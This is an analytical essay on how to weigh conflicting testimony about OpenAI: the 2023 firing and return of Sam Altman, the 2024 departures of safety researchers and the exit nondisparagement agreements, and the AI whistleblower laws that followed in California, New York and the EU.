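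Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed. The board made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive, then replaced her on Sunday with an outsider, Emmett Shear, while she was trying to bring Altman back. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, announced just before midnight that it was hiring Altman and Brockman. By the end of Monday, 747 of 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman returned late on Tuesday. Of the four directors who had removed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

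### Why the staff letter is weak testimony

The 97% of staff who signed the letter objected to how the directors had acted and what this would do to the company. Few of them could know whether Altman had misled the board, because few had seen what he told it, so the number of signatures is weak evidence on that question.

Two people who knew a great deal about the complaints against Altman still signed the staff letter. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field) describes evidence from the 2026 trial of OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and the company. Murati had reportedly passed screenshots and other complaints about Altman to Sutskever, who took the case to the board in a 52-page memo. Murati was then the first to sign the letter, and Sutskever signed it too. Murati told a Bloomberg conference in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably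 have fallen apart if she had not acted, so her signature did not mean she thought the complaints were false.

Employees also had money at stake. They were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and The Information reported that Altman's dismissal had put the sale in doubt. By Saturday night the sale seemed safe again, because staff were working to bring him back. An employee had good reason to sign the letter whether she cared only about her shares or sincerely thought the board had blundered.

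Colleagues could see who had signed the letter and, once nearly everyone had, who had not. Some employees felt pressured to sign, according to Wccftech. Anyone who expected Altman to win had a reason not to be among the last 23. But employees who didn't sign did not necessarily support the board. Zvi reports in *OpenAI #8* that the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner agreed that the directors should resign but refused to sign, partly because the letter did not demand that their replacements be independent.

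A threat to resign usually signals conviction because it puts employees' jobs at risk, but Microsoft's offer to hire everyone reduced that risk. Some risk remained, since the offer was only verbal and one employee doubted that Microsoft would make up for lost equity. Carter (2023), in *OpenAI staff are putting their visas at risk*, found that some signatories could have lost the right to work in the United States. Staff later admitted that few had wanted to move to Microsoft and that the letter was a bargaining chip, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023). The board gave way before anyone had to carry out the threat.

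The letter is good evidence that the staff wanted Altman back, but it is almost no evidence about his honesty. Unlike the Anthropic employees who publicly backed Jacob Coxon's warning in 2026, the signatories were also asking for something that would protect the value of their shares.

### The report of a letter about Q*

The day after Altman's return, Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) seemed to explain why he had been fired. Two unnamed sources said that several researchers had written to the board about a discovery that could threaten humanity. One source said that some at OpenAI thought a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star") might be a breakthrough towards AGI. Q* could solve maths problems at the level of a schoolchild, which was impressive because language models of the time were unreliable at maths.

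The Reuters reporters said they had not seen the letter, had received no reply from its supposed authors, and could not verify what Q* could do. Their sources described the letter as only one of several grievances behind the dismissal.

Other outlets soon contradicted parts of the story. The Verge's *A recent OpenAI breakthrough on the path to AGI* (2023) quoted an unnamed person as saying that the board never received such a letter and that research progress had played no role. AllSides' *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023) summarised a report by The Messenger, which was told by two people familiar with the board's thinking that the board had received no letter and that it was unclear whether anyone had written one. According to The Decoder, The Information reported on Q* but not on the letter.

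Some retellings dropped the caveats. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Board Didn't Receive A Letter About Q* stated that the board had reportedly fired Altman to stop him releasing a model that threatened humanity. Neither original source had made so strong a claim. Pixel Envy's *About That OpenAI ‘Breakthrough’* separated the questions of whether the board had received a letter, whether the letter had influenced the board, and whether the breakthrough was real.

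The Q* project was real. Altman called the report an "unfortunate leak", and The Decoder pointed out that he could easily have denied an invented story. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through problems step by step. According to *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning* (Metz, 2024), its internal name was "Strawberry", which press reports that summer had identified as the project formerly called Q*. Models of this kind became central to later progress in AI, so the researchers who were excited by school-level maths had noticed something important.

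The story that the board dismissed Altman over Q* may still be false. Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, whom The Decoder named as the main researchers behind Q*, left after Altman's dismissal and came back with him. Their support would be surprising if he had been removed for being reckless with their invention. In 2024 Toner denied under her own name that a technical advance had frightened the board. Nobody has published the letter, and the denials leave little reason to think it caused the dismissal, even if it existed.

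### What anonymity protects and what it costs

Reuters' source on Q* asked for anonymity because they were not authorized to speak for OpenAI. Without it, the public might not have heard of the project for months. Anonymity let the source disclose details that might have cost a named employee their job, such as the project's name and the level of maths it could do.

Readers could not tell what the anonymous sources risked or hoped to gain by talking, so they could not allow for bias as participants did in Birnbaum and Stegner's used-car experiments. A source might have been a frightened researcher, an ally of the board or someone who wanted OpenAI's technology to sound impressive. Some readers may also doubt that an unnamed source exists. A reputable news agency would take a great risk by inventing one, but readers have to trust the agency instead of judging the speaker themselves.

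In a 2020 Pew survey, 67% of American adults said journalists should use anonymous sources only in special cases, 15% found them generally acceptable and 18% said they were never acceptable. Experiments suggest that anonymous sources make a story somewhat less believable, though the results are not uniform. Sternadori and Thorson (2009) titled their paper *Anonymous Sources Harm Credibility of All Stories*, and Pjesivac and Rui (2014) found a similar loss among both American and Chinese readers. An earlier paper by Smith (2007) has the more cautious title *Impact of Unnamed Sources on Credibility Not Certain*. These experiments used ordinary news stories, so they do not show whether people would rather believe an unnamed researcher with a detailed account or a named one who can say only that she is worried.

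Anonymity also makes it hard to count witnesses. Three publications, each citing unnamed people, reported that Altman had misled directors while trying to remove Toner from the board. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, which checks her claims one by one, notes that all these accounts could have come from two people, Toner and McCauley.

Suppose a reader thinks such an allegation has a 20% chance of being true, and that a source is four times as likely to make it if it is true as if it is false. Three independent sources should raise the reader's estimate to 94%, but if one person spoke to all three publications, it should rise only to 50%.

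### Toner's explanation, six months later

Toner gave her first long account in May 2024, on The TED AI Show podcast. She said Altman had withheld information for years and sometimes lied outright (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). By her account, the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. Altman had not told directors that he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, she said, and he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She said he had also lied to other directors to get her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. She added that two executives had come to the board in October 2023 with screenshots of his "manipulation and lying", in Gizmodo's words.

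These claims were much easier to assess than "not consistently candid", but they varied in strength. Altman accepted that the board had not known ChatGPT's launch date, but said he had discussed release plans with it and that nobody had expected such a success. The highest guess in a staff betting pool was that 100,000 people would use ChatGPT in its first week. OpenAI said Altman had no personal financial interest in the fund. The allegation about safety processes was potentially the most serious, but Toner gave no details. Altman said he "very significantly" disagreed with her recollection.

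By then a law firm, WilmerHale, had reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board, interviewing dozens of people and examining more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that the old board had stated its reasons accurately and had dismissed Altman because it no longer trusted him, not because it was worried about product safety or the pace of development. The firm also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI did not publish the full report. The finding about safety is compatible with Toner's account, since directors can lose trust in a chief executive who misinforms them about safety checks even if they don't think any particular product is dangerous.

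The directors' long silence hurt them most in the first five days, when staff and investors had to choose sides. Employees knew what they might lose if Altman left but had no specific reason to want him gone. Even Shear threatened to resign unless the board showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. McCauley later testified in the Musk trial that directors had heard Altman and Brockman were phoning staff to tell them there had been an "evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Her account is second-hand, but it fits a week in which only one side was making its case to the staff. Without a fuller explanation from the board, rumours such as the Q* story spread.

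Toner explained herself only after she had lost the fight over Altman's removal. Hetzner observed that her remarks alone could look like sour grapes from a leader of a failed coup, but he thought they carried more weight because other people had recently made similar complaints about Altman. If she had given the same account on 17 November, it would have come from a sitting director who owned no shares in the company and had not yet lost.

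The directors may have had good reasons to stay quiet. Their evidence came partly from executives who still worked for the company, and publishing screenshots would probably have exposed them. These executives were in effect anonymous sources, and the board could not make them speak. Toner testified that Murati did not want to tell her own team how much she had influenced the decision. Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, Toner said, and "she didn't realize that she was the wind". A fuller statement might not have changed the outcome, because the share sale would still have given staff a reason to want Altman back.

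In 2026, McCauley and Murati confirmed under oath that Altman's honesty had been in doubt. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust him. Murati said he would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman replied that he "was not trying to deceive the board", as ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported. The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit, but the case was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, so the verdict did not settle who was right about the dismissal.

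### How to weigh conflicting accounts from one company

Some of the conflict between the directors and the staff disappears when disagreements about facts are separated from disagreements about judgement. The directors mainly claimed that Altman had misled the board, while the staff mainly claimed that dismissing him without warning was a terrible decision. Both claims could be true, and Murati apparently believed something close to both.

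For each disputed fact, a reader can ask who could have observed it and what each of those people stood to gain or lose.

| Speaker | What they could observe | What they had at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Independent directors | What Altman told the board | No shares, but their reputations depended on the decision |
| Murati | How Altman dealt with executives, and some of the board's reasoning | Her position in 2023; by 2026 she ran a rival AI company |
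| Most of the staff | Their own work and the effect of the dismissal on colleagues | Jobs, shares and in some cases visas |
| Altman | What he told people and what he meant by it | His job and reputation |
| Reuters' sources on Q* | Unknown | Unknown |

The directors' testimony about whether Altman misled the board should count for more than hundreds of signatures from people who had not seen the exchanges. Murati's agreement strengthens that testimony considerably, because she worked with him from a different position and had supported his return. Her complaints also predate the crisis. In a document from September 2022, which she apparently gave to Altman, she criticised the "constant panic" around projects and asked him to raise concerns with her directly. As with Roger Boisjoly's memo at Thiokol, nobody can attribute the document to hindsight, but it is about management and does not accuse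 Altman of lying.

The evidence is less clear on whether Altman intended to deceive. Only he knows his intentions, and he has the strongest reason to deny that he meant to deceive anyone. Dated messages could show whether he knew a statement was false when he made it, but more testimony from either side probably could not.

The staff's views deserve more weight on whether dismissing Altman was wise. They were well placed to predict that colleagues would leave, even if owning shares made some of them readier to say so. But their prediction was partly a threat, since they could make it come true by leaving.

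## The OpenAI departures of 2024 and the nondisparagement agreements

In the year after Sam Altman's return, many of the OpenAI employees who worked on the long-term dangers of AI left the company. At first hardly any of them explained why in public. A likely reason for their silence emerged in May 2024: OpenAI had been requiring departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made this promise, and threatening them with the loss of their vested equity if they refused.

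### Who left, and when

William Saunders, a research engineer, left in February 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher whose job included forecasting AI progress, followed in April. According to a *New York Times* report reprinted by the NZ Herald, he had urged Altman in 2023 to "pivot to safety". He said that Altman claimed to agree but that little changed. Kokotajlo told his team in a farewell email that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level intelligence.

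Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, announced on 14 May that he was leaving, and Jan Leike announced his resignation the next day. They had led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI created in 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI confirmed to CNN (2024) that it had begun to dissolve the team in the preceding weeks and was moving its members into other research groups. A spokesperson said this would help the company meet the team's goals. The Decoder reported that John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, took over Leike's role. Schulman left for Anthropic in August.

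The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months* covers the period from November 2023 to May 2024. OpenAI had dismissed two of the seven, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over an alleged leak. By August, only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained, according to an estimate by Kokotajlo reported in Fortune (2024).

Mira Murati left in September. Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*, reported staff complaints that the company had released o1 too early. Miles Brundage, who advised on preparing for AGI, resigned in October as OpenAI closed his team, and Lilian Weng, who led work on safety, left in November.

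### Leike's complaints

At first, Leike wrote only "I resigned". On 17 May, the day after his last day at work, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time and had reached a breaking point.

His most specific complaint was about resources. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power, which made its research harder and harder to do. He also thought OpenAI should put much more effort into preparing for its next models, including work on security, monitoring, resistance to attacks, confidentiality and effects on society.

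Nobody outside OpenAI could check whether its safety culture had declined, but the company had publicly promised the Superalignment team, when it launched the team, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Within days of Leike's statement, Fortune magazine reported that OpenAI had not delivered this. The company still had three years to do so, but it had already begun to dissolve the team.

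Altman replied that Leike was right that OpenAI had "a lot more to do" and that the company was committed to doing it. Leike joined Anthropic later that month to do similar research, so leaving did not end his career. But if his equity came with OpenAI's usual terms, he risked losing it by criticising the company, which had not yet withdrawn its threat to cancel departing employees' shares.

### What leavers had to sign

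Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed the exit terms on the day Leike posted his criticism. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) explained why so few former employees had been talking. Five days later, Vox published many of the documents.

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, which were stakes in a holding company and worked much like shares. The small print in OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) required departing employees to sign a "general release of claims" within 60 days or lose all their units, even vested ones. A general release is usually a promise not to sue over past events, so employees who noticed the clause had little reason to expect a ban on criticism. But the agreement also required the release to be in a form acceptable to the company, which left OpenAI free to add such a ban.

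When an employee resigned, OpenAI (2024) sent her a letter that repeated the 60-day condition. The release that came with it offered her nothing for signing except the right to keep the units she had already earned. In exchange, she gave up any legal claims that the law allowed her to waive, including claims over discrimination, retaliation and whistleblowing.

She also promised not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to anyone in a way likely to harm OpenAI's reputation. The promise had no end date and no exception for true criticism.

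Another clause required her to keep the terms secret "now and forever". She could discuss them with her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family, but she would be liable if any of them told someone else. She could not tell anyone else that a contract was keeping her quiet. If she broke these promises, OpenAI could demand damages and legal costs and take back her units.

The release let her give information to government agencies, but she had to give up any money an agency might recover on her behalf. Whistleblowers later complained to the US securities regulator that OpenAI's agreements discouraged people from reporting to it.

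Departing employees often had much less than 60 days to decide whether to sign. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week to study them, and an OpenAI representative replied that the company required a signature within seven days. A second employee asked for two more weeks and was told that refusing to sign "could impact your equity". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Piper that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

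Most people signed. One person who refused and hired a lawyer then received new papers with a different threat, that he could not take part in future tender offers (the company's occasional share sales) unless he signed. OpenAI could therefore leave him with millions of dollars' worth of units he had no practical way to sell, while truthfully stating that it had never cancelled anyone's equity.

The holding company's agreement supported this threat by letting the company decide who could take part in each sale. It also let the company buy back a former employee's units at any time for what it called fair market value. Another clause let it cancel the units of anyone whose continued membership it judged, in good faith, to be seriously harmful to its interests. A lawyer might have had trouble ruling out the use of this clause against a public critic.

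### Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo did not sign. He wrote on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, that the equity he was giving up probably made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. When another user asked what he meant, he confirmed that for every $100 the family had, he had given up $85 and kept $15.

He later told the *New York Times* that the equity was worth about $1.7 million. If both figures are right, the family had about $2 million, and losing the equity would have left at most about $300,000. These estimates are rough because Kokotajlo found the units hard to value.

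On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, "regardless of whether you executed the agreement", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). That promise covered people who had refused to sign, so Kokotajlo kept the equity he had expected to lose.

Kokotajlo's refusal is still good evidence that he was sincere, because its value as evidence depends on what he expected when he refused. Some people on LessWrong doubted that a court would let OpenAI take back vested equity. Even if Kokotajlo had thought he had a 50% chance of keeping his, he would have been accepting an expected loss of about $850,000.

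Kokotajlo may also have gained from his refusal. Simeon_c called it a public service and suggested raising money to compensate him. Another user argued that people who sign such agreements with a major AI company should not lead AI safety organisations or work on AI policy. Kokotajlo was likely to want such a job, so staying independent had some professional value. It is hard to believe that this alone would have persuaded a contented employee to risk most of his family's wealth.

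Kokotajlo's refusal showed that he distrusted OpenAI, but people had to hear his reasons to judge whether his distrust was justified. He wrote that he wanted to remain able to criticise the company but was not sure what he would want to say, and he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

One of the claims Kokotajlo made in June 2024 was specific enough to check. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint board that was supposed to review new models before release. Kokotajlo said Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval, and that some OpenAI staff believed it contained GPT-4, then unreleased. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. It later acknowledged that some of them had used an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand. Kokotajlo had heard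 about the missing approval only secondhand, but Microsoft's admission confirmed it. If he had signed OpenAI's nondisparagement agreement, telling a reporter this could have cost him his equity.

### Altman's apology and the signatures

OpenAI first told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told her this was a change of policy as they understood it. OpenAI may well never have carried out the threat, but a company seldom needs to carry out such a threat if most people sign.

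On 18 May, a day after Piper's first article, Altman apologised. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity and wrote that it should never have been there. He called this one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" while running OpenAI. He wrote of the provision, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

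The documents Vox published four days later made these accounts harder to believe. Kwon had signed the letter telling departing employees they had to sign a release to keep their units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release itself. Altman had signed the holding company's April 2023 agreement three times, once for its manager and twice for its members.

Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that Altman did know, but his signatures don't prove he did. The agreement is more than 50 pages of dense legal text, and a chief executive might sign it on a lawyer's advice without reading the clause about releases. The evidence against Kwon is stronger, because his letter was short and stated the condition plainly. When Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the holding company's agreement without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly.

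In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. One of them, the researcher Todor Markov, declared that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew about the exit practices and how involved he was in them, according to Fortune (2025). Markov was by then working for Anthropic, a competitor, which is some reason to treat his claim with caution.

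Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reported that Altman, Kwon and Lightcap took questions from staff about the agreements on 22 May. OpenAI then removed the nondisparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it unless their agreement was "mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Senior people are the most likely to have negotiated such terms, so some of the best-informed former insiders may have remained bound.

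The company was less clear about share sales. It told Vox that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", and that it did not expect this to change. This did not address people who criticised OpenAI or refused to sign, though it might reassure someone who had joined a competitor. When US senators later asked OpenAI to give up its power to exclude people from sales, it repeated only that it would not cancel equity.

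### Why silence stopped being evidence

If former employees are free to speak, their silence is mildly reassuring. Suppose 100 people leave a company and 50 of them are seriously worried about its conduct. With no restrictions on what they can say, 20 of the worried people criticise it publicly and the other 80 leavers say nothing. Only 30 of those 80 are worried, so the chance that a silent leaver is worried is 38%, compared with 50% for all leavers.

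Now suppose that the company threatens everyone's equity and only one of the worried people refuses to sign. The other 99 leavers stay silent, and 49 of them are worried. The chance that a silent leaver is worried is now 49%, compared with 50% for all leavers, so an observer learns almost nothing from her silence.

An observer who does not know about the contract will still find silence reassuring and put the figure at 38%. The public was in this position before Piper's article. The ban on criticism made silence nearly worthless as evidence, but people still treated it as evidence because the secrecy clause hid the ban from them.

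The nondisparagement agreements may have affected the board crisis of November 2023. Former employees might have been able to confirm or contradict the directors' claim that Altman was not candid with them, but anyone who had signed a release like the one Vox published could not safely have supported the directors in public. The lack of support from former staff therefore should not have counted against the directors.

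A refusal to sign, by contrast, becomes a much stronger sign of worry than ordinary criticism. In the example, the one person who refuses is certainly worried, but real people may refuse for other reasons. The OpenAI release also waived claims over pay, discrimination and harassment, so an employee who planned to sue her manager had good reason not to sign it, even if she thought the company's models were safe. Kokotajlo had told colleagues why he was leaving, so that kind of explanation is unlikely in his case.

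The contracts also made praise less convincing. When Sutskever left, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". He may have meant it, but readers who later learned about the exit terms could not know whether he would have felt free to write the opposite. Nolan (2025) noted the following January that Sutskever had still not publicly criticised the company's approach to safety. By then OpenAI had released most former employees from their nondisparagement agreements, so his silence was somewhat more informative, unless his agreement was mutual and therefore still in force.

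### Whether most leavers had anything to say

Perhaps most former employees had no serious complaint and the contracts suppressed very little. Signing is weak evidence of how worried someone was, because even an employee with real doubts might not give up a million dollars to post criticism that few people would read.

The staff's behaviour in November 2023 gives this objection some support. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* argues that the crisis showed that a vast majority of employees preferred to work at a conventional start-up. Employees with that preference would probably have had little to say about reckless development when they left.

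OpenAI's release of its former employees from the agreements in May 2024 is a better test. If the contracts had been silencing many critics, we would expect many of them to have spoken afterward, and some did. In June, a group of current and former employees published an open letter asking AI companies to let staff speak about risks. The twelve who asked to join the Musk case in 2025 accused OpenAI of betraying its founding mission, and several of them, including Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, soon signed another letter opposing its plans to restructure, according to Fortune.

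These numbers are small. OpenAI has not published how many people it released from the agreements, but if there were 200, the twelve would make up at most 6% of them. Their main complaint in court was also about OpenAI's duties as a nonprofit, not whether its models were dangerous. Schulman, who left in August 2024, after the release, said he was not leaving because of a lack of support for safety research.

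Even after the release, former employees remained bound by confidentiality agreements, and many needed OpenAI's cooperation to sell their units. In July 2026, Ho, a former OpenAI researcher, told Roytburg (2026) that he worried about what would happen to his vested equity, which he still could not sell and which made up a "huge proportion" of his net worth. Someone in his position has an obvious reason to avoid a quarrel with the company, though he did not say that this kept him from criticising it.

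The objection is weakest for the safety staff. If Kokotajlo's estimate is right, nearly half of them had left by August 2024. He told Fortune that the departures were not coordinated and that people were "individually giving up". This is a critic's interpretation of other people's decisions, and it would be more convincing if compared with the departure rate for OpenAI's other teams. But Leike, Saunders and Kokotajlo all gave similar reasons for their own disillusionment, and Leike had led many of these people.

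Most of OpenAI's former employees probably had no serious warning to give, but a sizeable minority of its safety researchers probably did. Before May 2024, outsiders had no good way to find this out. The nondisparagement agreements hurt OpenAI's defenders too, because former employees who thought the company was careful could not prove that they were free to criticize it.

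## The right-to-warn letter and the whistleblower laws that followed, 2024 to 2026

After OpenAI dropped its nondisparagement clauses, former employees could criticise the company, but their confidentiality agreements could still stop them from giving their reasons. On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter about this, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

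| Company | Former staff, named | Former staff, anonymous | Current staff, named | Current staff, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI all withheld their names. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had previously worked at Anthropic, was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. The former OpenAI employees who signed included Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders. The anonymous signatures fit the signatories' statement that some of them feared retaliation.

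The eminent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Hinton had left Google the year before, but Bengio and Russell were academics. The insiders evidently thought support from outside experts would make them more credible.

### What the signatories asked for

The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about their models' abilities and the weaknesses of their safeguards, but have little duty to tell governments and none to tell the public. That leaves employees among the few people who can hold the companies to account. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

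They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. Companies would not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity or similar benefits.
2. They would give staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. They would let staff raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
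4. They would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and already had an anonymous hotline for staff. A week earlier, it had set up a Safety and Security Committee, but VentureBeat noted that many of its members sat on OpenAI's board. The signatories wanted a channel that also reached people outside the company.

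The fourth principle was the most controversial. Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher at OpenAI, objected that it would let safety staff disclose secrets whenever they judged it right, and that such disclosures could be dangerous. He also warned that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings. If he was right, insiders would know less and their warnings would be less useful.

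To limit this risk, the signatories accepted that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous process if the company had one. But they did not say who would decide whether a process had failed. If a board investigates a concern and rejects it, the employee and the company may disagree about whether the process failed. The letter's explicit exception for trade secrets also appears only in the third principle.

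The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a person reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. It does not help someone who suspects no violation or who wants to warn the public.

### The securities complaint and the Senate hearing

Existing law already covered part of the OpenAI whistleblowers' grievance. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules forbid companies to obstruct reports of possible securities violations, and in July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that the whistleblowers had sent the SEC a complaint about OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up the rewards that the SEC pays for useful tips.

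The exit papers that Vox published in May allowed reports to government agencies, so the allegation about consent probably concerned other documents. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to make such reports and that it had already removed the nondisparagement terms.

On 17 September, four insiders testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee: Saunders, former OpenAI director Helen Toner, Margaret Mitchell (formerly of Google) and David Evan Harris (formerly of Meta). Saunders made the claim that was easiest to check, that for long periods security weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass OpenAI's access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. Investigators could check it against security logs and with former colleagues. He also said, though nobody could check it at the time, that AGI might be only three years away.

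Toner told the senators that the public greatly underestimated how seriously the leading companies took the goal of building AGI. Harris, drawing on his time at Meta, argued that voluntary self-regulation did not work. Toner and Saunders asked for legal protection for whistleblowers.

### The letters about SB 1047

California's legislature had by then passed SB 1047, which would have required companies to test their most expensive models for catastrophic risks and made them liable for some failures. It would also have protected whistleblowers. OpenAI's Jason Kwon wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that the federal government should handle such regulation and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. Kokotajlo and Saunders replied in their own letter that they had resigned because they no longer trusted OpenAI to develop AI safely. They pointed out that Sam Altman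 had repeatedly called for regulation.

In September more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI publicly supported the bill. One was Jan Leike, by then at Anthropic. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had told the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. The bill's opponents inside the industry were mainly executives and senior scientists, such as Meta's Yann LeCun.

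Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. He objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security. He did not say that the employees were wrong about the danger, so the veto is weak evidence of whether he believed them.

### What the later laws protect

Wiener tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The law took effect in January 2026 and gives its strongest protection to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, this definition could cover most people whose work relates to safety or only a small team, and a court may have to decide. Contractors have no protection, although AI companies often hire them to test models.

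SB 53 lets a covered employee report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety even if the company has broken no law. But the danger must come from a catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. LawAI points out that a model that threatened hundreds of people at different times and in different ways might not meet this definition.

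Other employees can report violations of the law to the state. These violations now include some false statements about safety, because SB 53 prohibits large AI companies from materially misleading the public about whether they are following their published safety frameworks.

The employee may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. If she sues over retaliation, she has to show that her report probably contributed to it. The company must then prove, to a higher standard, that it would have acted the same way without the report. The statute, as published by FindLaw, also provides for legal fees and for court orders to stop the retaliation while the case continues. The state can also fine the company up to $10,000, a trivial amount for a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

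Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report to directors every quarter. LawAI notes that an employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the law protects her from retaliation only if she also has reasonable cause for that belief.

New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. The bill as introduced had one (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*), but the Senate's June 2025 version did not. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the governor's March 2026 amendments removed it, apparently because the firm compared them with an earlier draft. Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, explained the omission by saying that New York's labour law already covered most or all of the same conduct, according to MultiState's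 *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

Bores had a good case. Section 740 of New York's labour law, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, covers former employees and most independent contractors. They may report a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" to a supervisor or a public body, including Congress. The danger doesn't have to involve a broken law or a minimum number of deaths. They must normally give the employer a chance to fix the problem before going to a public body, unless the danger is imminent or they reasonably believe their supervisor already knows and will do nothing.

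An employee who wins under section 740 can get her job and lost pay back, plus punitive damages if the employer acted maliciously. But if her case had no basis, a court can order her to pay the employer's legal costs, which may deter people who are unsure how strong their evidence is.

The EU's AI Act protects whistleblowers through a 2019 directive on reporting breaches of EU law, which has applied to breaches of the Act since August 2026. The directive covers employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff, as well as relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. Whistleblowers can report internally or to the authorities, including through an anonymous online channel that the EU's AI Office opened in November 2025. If an employer takes action against someone who has made a report, it has to prove it had another reason, and national courts can award compensation.

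Unlike the American laws, the directive also protects some disclosures to the public, for example if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. It lets people reveal trade secrets if they reasonably believe this is necessary to expose a breach. An employee in San Francisco can use the AI Office's channel, but the directive may not help her if her American employer then dismisses her.

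### The federal bill

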